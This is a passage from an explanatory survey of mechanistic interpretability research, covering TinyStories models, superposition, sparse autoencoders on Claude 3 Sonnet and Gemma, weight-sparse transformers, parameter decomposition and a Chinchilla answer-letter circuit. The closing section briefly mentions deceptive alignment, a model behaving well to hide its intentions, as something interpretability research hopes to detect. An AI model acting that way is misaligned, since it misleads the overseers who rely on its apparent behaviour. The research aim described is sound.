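| Parameters in layers | Shapes compared | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
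|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2 layers, width 128 / 8 layers, width 64 | 6.43 / 6.14 | 4.75 / 4.45 | 5.23 / 4.34 |
| 6.3 million | 2 layers, width 512 / 8 layers, width 256 | 7.72 / 7.72 | 7.90 / 8.02 | 7.76 / 7.92 |
| 12.6 million | 1 layer, width 1,024 / 4 layers, width 512 | 7.77 / 8.35 | 7.47 / 8.50 | 6.09 / 8.34 |
| 25.2 million | 2 layers, width 1,024 / 8 layers, width 512 | 8.22 / 8.34 | 8.52 / 8.95 | 8.04 / 8.05 |

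Extra depth makes a large difference only when the shallower model has a single layer. Otherwise the deeper and wider models get similar grades, except at the smallest size, where the wider model does better. The grades have no error ranges, so the small gaps may be due to chance. The large gain over one-layer models fits the earlier work on toy transformers, in which a second layer made induction heads possible.

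### Sixteen attention heads and six neurons

Eldan and Li also wrote that their models appear "substantially more interpretable" than larger ones. They based this on the attention heads of one model and a few neurons from two models.

Eldan and Li examined the attention heads of a model with one layer, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. They plotted where each head attended in a single paragraph about Lucy and Tom, who go to the park to look for a banana. Several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, with a different distance for each head. Others seemed to respond to meaning. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", and in another to "park". In a third, most words attended to the names "Tom" and "Lucy". Li told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that they had checked only models with one attention layer and that deeper models become messier.

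The plots show where the heads attended but not what they contributed to the prediction. In the "banana" head, even the token "the" just before "park" attended to "banana", yet the model correctly wrote "park". Eldan and Li did not ablate any of these heads, so we can't tell which ones the model needed.

The TinyStories paper studied individual neurons by running 20 stories (about 8,000 tokens) through a model with 1 million parameters and listing the tokens that activated each chosen neuron most. To avoid cherry-picking, it used the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to actions such as "pushed" and "kicked". The first neuron of another layer responded to adjectives. The neuron with the highest activation anywhere in the model responded when a story introduced its main character. In GPT-2 XL, the paper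 found no clear role for the first two neurons of one layer.

The comparison covers four of about 2,000 neurons in the small model and two of about 300,000 in GPT-2 XL. The models differ in both size and training text, so either could explain the result. The comparison also relies on 20 children's stories, in which a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to legal language or computer code would have nothing clear to respond to. Eldan and Li called the evidence preliminary and said much more work was needed.

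In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Eldan and Li each suggested a reason small models might be easier to interpret. Eldan argued that a large network can solve a problem in many ways, most of them messy, while a small one has too few neurons for a messy solution. Li thought that small models learn only basic skills, which are the ones people can understand.

However, the superposition hypothesis suggests that having fewer neurons should make each one harder to interpret. According to the hypothesis, a network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons will use each neuron for several features. This makes the neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.

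### One neuron and 475 features

In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) examined a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Anders used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary for the second-layer MLP had 32,768 features, with about 30 active on a typical token.

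Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations, so it can involve many neurons. For every feature, Anders found the neuron that contributed most to its direction. Neuron 703 was the top contributor for 475 features, while the average for the layer's 4,096 neurons was eight.

Neuron 703 may have supplied only a small part of each of those 475 features' directions, even though it contributed more than any other neuron. For most of the features that Anders examined, the ten neurons that contributed most together supplied less than half of the direction.

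Anders labelled about 100 of the 475 features with the highest activations. Some activated on "Once upon a time" or the moral of a story, and others on excited sentences likely to end in an exclamation mark. These features were fairly easy to label, but their directions had only a small component along neuron 703. The 50 features that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703 were harder to understand. Studying this model one neuron at a time, as Eldan and Li did, would therefore have missed many of the clearest patterns.

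The count of 475 features depends on an imperfect autoencoder. When its reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, the model's loss rose by about 25%, compared with 115% when Anders removed the MLP. Some of the features may therefore come from the autoencoder and not the model. The model is also much larger than the 1-million-parameter model whose neurons Eldan and Li inspected, so neurons could still be clearer at that smaller size.

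Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) found something similar in the one-layer model. In *Codebook Features*, they fine-tuned it so that parts of its internal state had to be a sum of a few vectors from a learned list. These vectors detected simple patterns in the text better than the best individual neurons did.

### Changing the width while keeping the stories

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories. All used the same stories in the same order and the same random seed. The models differed in the number of MLP neurons per layer and in how many could be active at once. In most of the models, only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons in each layer passed on their output at each token. The others had no such limit, as in an ordinary dense transformer.

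To score interpretability, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the texts that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to judge whether each of 20 other examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 random neurons per model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
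|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The second model has the usual ratio of neurons to width and predicted text as well as the sparse one. Its score is not far above guessing, which is strong evidence that simple training text is not enough to make neurons interpretable. Among the dense models, the score rises with the number of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts and contrary to Eldan's argument. However, the intervals overlap or touch, and the experiment didn't vary depth or the width of the residual stream. The experiment also used a stricter test than Eldan and Li, who looked only at the tokens that most activated a neuron.

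The last two models have the same number of neurons, so the difference between them must come from the limit on how many can be active. The limit also made it possible to explain some predictions with very few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left active, it kept 95% of that probability. Removing just those 11 left about 20%. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. These tests removed only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still worked normally.

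Korznikov and colleagues then studied how neurons become polysemantic. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. By their measure, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together" and expressions of time after "upon". The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a model that processes English. It doesn't prove that ordinary training produces them for the same reason, because the researchers imposed the compression deliberately.

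### SimpleStories

By 2025 the faults of the TinyStories dataset were well known. Finke and colleagues found the exact phrase "Once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. The dataset also contains duplicates, stray characters and some graphic violence. According to the SimpleStories project page, the violence comes from the instruction to write a bad ending. The stories have no labels, and Eldan and Li did not release all the code used to produce them.

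SimpleStories, the replacement by Finke and colleagues, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, such as "Betrayal", "pirates", "noir" and "a twist ending". It also specified the type and first letter of the opening word, which prevented most stories from starting the same way. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the stories.

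The instructions also serve as labels, so a researcher who finds a possible "betrayal" feature can check whether it is active in the stories about betrayal. The labels are unreliable, though. Given a story and the list of possible topics, GPT-4o-mini picked the labeled topic 49% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. It picked the labeled style only 14.5% of the time. Finke and colleagues consider these figures a lower limit on label quality, because they made little effort to improve GPT-4o-mini's answers.

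Finke and colleagues released the code for generating the stories and training the models, along with five models of 1.25 million to 35 million parameters. Each takes at most 12 hours to train on an A100, a newer card than the V100. According to GPT-based grading, the models write better than the four-layer TinyStories model. But much of the improvement comes from the tokeniser, whose vocabulary of 4,096 tokens suits the stories. On the same SimpleStories text, using it instead of GPT-2's tokeniser raised the coherence grade by 26.7 points out of 100. They did not train a matching tokeniser for TinyStories, so it is unclear how much the new stories help on their own.

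To see how the text affects a model's weights, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories and another on SimpleStories, then calculated how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of the text to "once", and between 6% and 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all the strongest links joined pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". This shows that faults in the data end up in the weights, where a researcher could mistake them for something important about language. It doesn't show that SimpleStories models are easier to understand overall, and Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of that.

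The repetition in TinyStories may help explain why such small models could learn from it, because text that reuses the same phrases is easier to predict, however simple or difficult its words are. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, challenge the idea that child-level language explains the models' success. The SimpleStories models suggest that small models don't need quite so much repetition, although their training text is still far more uniform than web pages.

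### What a model of children's stories can stand for

Some mechanisms in these models are useful for almost any English text. For example, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a circuit in a six-layer TinyStories model with a modified MLP. The circuit combines words such as "not" with features for good or bad sentiment, although the paper says this example was cherry-picked. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) suggests that TinyStories is suitable for simple circuits, such as the one for indirect objects, but is unlikely to produce very intricate ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise note that the neurons in their model specialise in surface grammar, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or broad knowledge of the world.

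Other mechanisms may exist only because the models were trained on stories. A neuron that detects when the main character is introduced is useful when nearly every text has a main character, and 16.5% of TinyStories contain the words "a little girl named". It would be much less useful for web pages. Li speculated on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that GPT-4 might also have neurons that track a main character, but thought they would be very hard to find among so many others.

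These models are better suited to studying general claims about how networks learn, because such claims depend less on what the text is about. Examples include the effect of sparsity on neurons and the relationship between compute and model size. Eldan and Li found that the best model size seemed to grow as a power of the training compute, as it does in large language models, though they had few data points. Eldan told The Cognitive Revolution that it was "completely open" whether behaviour seen in TinyStories models would also appear in large ones.

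## Methods developed on small models and scaled up

Researchers can develop a method on a small model and then use it on a large one, even if the two models have different circuits. The clearest example is the sparse autoencoder, which Anders used to find features in a TinyStories model. Anthropic published sparse autoencoder results for a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and for one of its commercial models in May 2024. But even when a method runs on a large model, its explanations can leave out much of what the model does.

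### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons would be convenient units for analysing an MLP, but many are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). A researcher who sees this neuron activate learns little about what the model has detected.

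According to the superposition hypothesis, some neurons respond to several unrelated features because a model represents features as directions and needs more directions than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other. If two directions are 84 degrees apart, a feature with a strength of 5 adds about 0.5 to the reading for the other feature. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because few are active at once and weak readings can be ignored. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks learn such arrangements when the features in their training data are sparse.

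Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which few neurons could be active at a time. Even when only one neuron could be active, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then only ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

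The group concluded that this approach could not produce fully monosemantic language models and turned to analysing the activations of trained models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the model as it is and looks for feature directions in its activations. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results. For an activation x:

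strengthᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction = Σᵢ strengthᵢ × dᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. (Many versions also add a constant to the reconstruction.) Training adjusts the weights w, the biases b and the directions d to minimise:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × Σᵢ strengthᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

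For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

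The first two features together reproduce the activation perfectly, but the third does so alone with a lower penalty. Slightly understating the third feature's strength gives the lowest loss, so the penalty introduces a small error even when the dictionary contains exactly the right feature.

The encoder can recognise the third feature with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −20. The activation (3, 4) then gives 9 + 16 − 20 = 5. The activation (5, 0), which is the first feature alone, gives 15 − 20 = −5, and ReLU turns this into zero.

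In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so the autoencoder has to learn them from millions or billions of activations. The loss doesn't measure what the features mean or how they affect the model's predictions, so researchers can check the result by examining both.

### Two studies in 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the stream had dimensions.

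They scored interpretability with an automated method from OpenAI, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses only that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one layer, the feature for the number 5 scored 0.57, words beginning with "w" 0.55, parts of names 0.33, and legal terms 0.19. The fifth, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activity.

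On average, the features scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream and directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that the scoring was partly responsible, because features near the output may be best described by the tokens they promote, and the language model was not given that information.

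They also tested the features on the indirect-object task in the 410M model. By patching selected features, they moved the model's predictions towards those for a sentence with a different name. This took fewer patches than the same experiment with principal components, a standard way of dividing activations into directions. But dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty could not get as close to the target predictions, because their reconstructions were less accurate.

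Bricken and colleagues chose an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They could train it with little compute on far more text than usual (100 billion tokens), and each feature's effect on the logits was nearly linear. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. At six operations per parameter per activation, training that autoencoder takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over an hour on a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second. Generating the activations with the transformer takes additional time.

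One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can look clear to someone who sees only the text that activates it most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which tokens they made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

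One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of other languages. Forcing the feature to a high value made the model write Arabic script. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer with a different random seed found a feature whose activity correlated with the original feature's at 0.91.

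The group also trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomly shuffled weights, to test whether patterns in the text alone could have produced some of the interpretable features. This autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others, so the richer features from the trained transformer must depend on what it had learned.

The features found depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did: one mainly to its letters, one mainly to its digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries merge into broader ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue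 against this view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people used. They applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time, by training three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model.

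| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Several findings from the one-layer model also held in the larger model. Randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features tested in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Features again split as the dictionary grew, with one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

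Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in English prose. When the researchers set this feature to three times its usual maximum, Sonnet output a false error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Sonnet output the result that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Increasing a feature for addition made Sonnet output 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

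These interventions are good evidence that the features influence Sonnet's answers, but weaker evidence about what the features do on ordinary text, because the researchers pushed the features far beyond their normal range. In the best-known example, they set a feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues did not publish the total computation they used or the size of Sonnet. The computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and they used smaller runs to find the best balance between the two. An autoencoder's size also depends on the width of the model it is trained on. The largest autoencoder covers only one position in Sonnet, but even if Sonnet's residual stream were only 1,600 wide, like that of the largest GPT-2, it would have about 107 billion parameters,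 more than the whole of Chinchilla.

### What the features leave out

The largest dictionary was still incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only about 60% of them had their own feature. Whether a concept had one depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. If this pattern continued, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of broader ones. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

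The features' names can also be misleading. When the bridge feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge, but at lower strengths the feature also responded to other landmarks in San Francisco. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security".

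Templeton and colleagues had no systematic measure of the opposite error, in which a feature stays inactive on text that fits its description. They did check that the bridge feature was active on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. Researchers were still working on the problem the following year, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

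The features also don't capture everything in the activations. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. If the model uses information in the unexplained part, an account of its behaviour in terms of features will be incomplete.

Replacing the one-layer transformer's MLP activations with their reconstruction from the 4,096-feature dictionary kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. These percentages overstate the quality of the reconstruction because the baseline is a model with the MLP removed altogether.

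A stricter measure is how much training compute the original model needed to perform as well as the modified one. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites the finding that when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer, GPT-4 did no better than it had after 10% of its training compute. The method ran on GPT-4, but its description of a single layer lost most of what later training had added.

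Larger dictionaries may not eliminate the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. According to *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation cannot predict part of this error. That part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the rest of the error does, but it still harms the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

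### Open dictionaries and the single graphics card

Outside researchers did not have Sonnet's weights, so they could not use Anthropic's dictionaries for experiments on it. GPT-2 small was again the practical choice. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, and OpenAI later released its own for the same model.

Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope (2024), a collection for newer models. It covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

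Much of the work outside Google moved to models with a few billion parameters, because Google had already done the most expensive step, training the dictionaries of features. The smaller Gemma 2 model takes up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer adds about 75 million parameters, or 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Both fit on an ordinary consumer graphics card. In 2022, a researcher with one such card would typically have patched GPT-2 small or trained a toy model. With the same card, a researcher could now look up which features are active in a much more capable model and test the effect of changing them. Most groups still could not train a comparable set of dictionaries from scratch, so they depended on Google's choices of layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity.

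By then, opinion about the method was more divided. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear classifiers trained on activations were better than sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team made research on the method a lower priority. This result concerned practical usefulness, and a method that did poorly on such a test could still help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for. Work on the method has continued. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes an account of features based on the model's weights, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tries to make the dictionaries more robust.

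Explaining how features produce one another has been harder than finding them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI note that one earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another, which Anthropic applied to its commercial models, gave smaller circuits but could not fully explain where attention heads attend. Both methods treat the trained model as fixed. Gao and colleagues instead trained small models so that their circuits would be easier to understand.

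### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues published work in which they removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, allowing about a quarter to be active.

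The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks to test them. Each task had two possible answers, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits consisted of individual neurons and single channels within attention heads, which are much smaller units than the whole heads in the GPT-2 small circuit.

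At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones.
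2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict a model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with "]" or, when one list is inside another, with "]]". One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for "]]". Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the model should fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it write "]]" after a simple list. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score on its original task, because they check its predictions about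 the whole model on new prompts.

Even so, the circuits were not completely separate from the rest of the model. The main components for counting brackets had 283 connections to other parts, and the researchers had left out further components with another 1,217 connections. They doubted that anyone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some neurons also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

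Within the range Gao and colleagues tested, making a model sparser at a fixed size gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both the circuits and the predictions. But they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The computation required is a more serious obstacle. Training and running sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for dense models of similar ability, because graphics cards are built to multiply full matrices and the training method keeps calculating updates for the weights it sets to zero. Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, but they consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way. A single graphics card that would need 200 years to train GPT-3 would need 20,000 to 200,000 years to train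 a sparse equivalent, unless the method becomes more efficient.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, using "bridges" that translate between them at every layer. In one test they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and success on two selected signals doesn't show that the rest of their computations match.

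### Decomposing parameters

In May 2026, Goodfire introduced a method that works on ordinary dense models and divides up their parameters instead of their activations. Braun and colleagues tested it on a four-layer transformer trained on part of the Pile, with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings.

Their method treats a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. It works as follows:

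1. Write each of the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, as a sum of such pieces plus a small remainder, so that the total equals the original matrix.
2. Train a separate network to assign every piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between g and 1 and run the model. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be kept, removed or weakened. Choose some of these numbers at random, and search for others that do as much damage as possible.
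4. Adjust the pieces and their importances to keep the predictions close to the original model's, while making as few pieces as possible important at each token.

Searching for damaging combinations in step 3 catches explanations that work only by coincidence. Suppose one piece adds 4 to a logit and another subtracts 4. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss them. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 4, which shows that both matter.

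The result contained about 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. As with GPT-4 above, the last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
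| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Braun and colleagues compare these results favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced nearly the whole model while OpenAI replaced one layer. The models are too different for this comparison to show which method is better. The measure is also very strict because loss falls slowly late in training, so an increase of only 0.01 here is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute.

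The decomposition held up less well against deliberate attack. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the model still wrote partly sensible text. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so the predictions had almost nothing in common. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they haven't established how much resistance is enough.

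The same kind of search exposed a weakness in small circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found a circuit of six pieces that raised this to 0.895. Four of them carry information about the word "princess" to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb by promoting a pronoun. When the researchers switched back on the worst combination of other pieces that the search found, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit built to withstand such combinations needed 150 pieces and kept the probability at 0.443.

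The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't include the parts that suppress other answers. Braun and colleagues believe most published circuit-finding methods have this problem, because they don't search for damaging combinations. If so, the high scores of many small circuits, including some that beat the full model, overstate how much those circuits explain.

The decomposition also raises doubts about attention heads as units of analysis. One head in the second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But most of the layer's other heads partly perform the same function. A single piece of the query matrix, spread across the heads, produced much of their attention to recent tokens, and removing it reduced that attention throughout the layer. Researchers who list heads separately could therefore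 count one mechanism as several, or miss the part of it in other heads.

Unlike the dictionaries of activations, the decomposition did not split into narrower parts when more parts were available. The researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed about the same. They also compared the decomposition with transcoders, which learn a dictionary for predicting an MLP's output from its input. With each method's usual training, the decomposition predicted more accurately for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

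Finally, Braun and colleagues used what they had learned about the pieces to rewrite by hand part of the mechanism the model uses to predict emoticons. They report that the change had a predictable effect. Such an edit directly tests an explanation of the weights, but they have shown it for only one behaviour in a 67-million-parameter model.

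## Behaviours that small models lack

Small models may lack most of the behaviour that people want to explain, in which case they contain no circuits for it. For example, Lieberum and colleagues hope that interpretability will help detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal its intentions, but nobody expects to find deceptive alignment in GPT-2 small.

A 2023 study of Chinchilla examined the ability to answer a multiple-choice question with the right letter, which small models of the time lacked. It tested whether methods developed on small models would work on this behaviour in a large one.

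### Knowing an answer and giving its letter

The MMLU test has about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four answers marked (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways, by the letter each model ranked highest and by the answer text it ranked highest.

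| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

On a test this long, 32% is well above chance. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't match it to an answer letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to "concent" when one of them is "concent". Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than guessing. The smaller models' average loss equalled ln 4 (about 1.39 nats), the loss from giving each letter a probability of 25%, so they had learned that the answer must be A, B, C or D but not how to choose among them.

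### Forty-five components out of 5,200

Lieberum and colleagues began with logit attribution, which takes less compute than patching all of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. They multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix and divided by a scaling factor shared by all components to get the component's direct effect on each letter's logit. One ordinary run of the model is enough to calculate this for every component.

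Raising all four letters equally doesn't help the model choose, so the researchers subtracted the average:

net effect = effect on the correct letter − average effect on A, B, C and D

For example, a head might add 2.0 to the correct letter and 0.4 to each of the other three. The average is 0.8, so the head's net effect is 1.2.

They averaged the results over 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla does well. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. This percentage leaves out the components that lowered the correct letter's logit, so it isn't a share of the model's accuracy. The researchers therefore also patched in all 45 outputs from a question with a different correct answer. The model then mostly gave the other question's letter, which shows that these components carry most of the information about the choice.

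Patching the 45 components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Head 24.18 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect because it works mainly through later heads.

Logit attribution, patching and attention pattern inspection came from work on smaller models and ran on Chinchilla with little change, but interpreting their results was harder.

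### The correct letter heads

The 32 heads fell into four loose groups. Some attended about equally to all the letters, and some mostly to one fixed letter. Others late in the model seemed to amplify existing information. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output.

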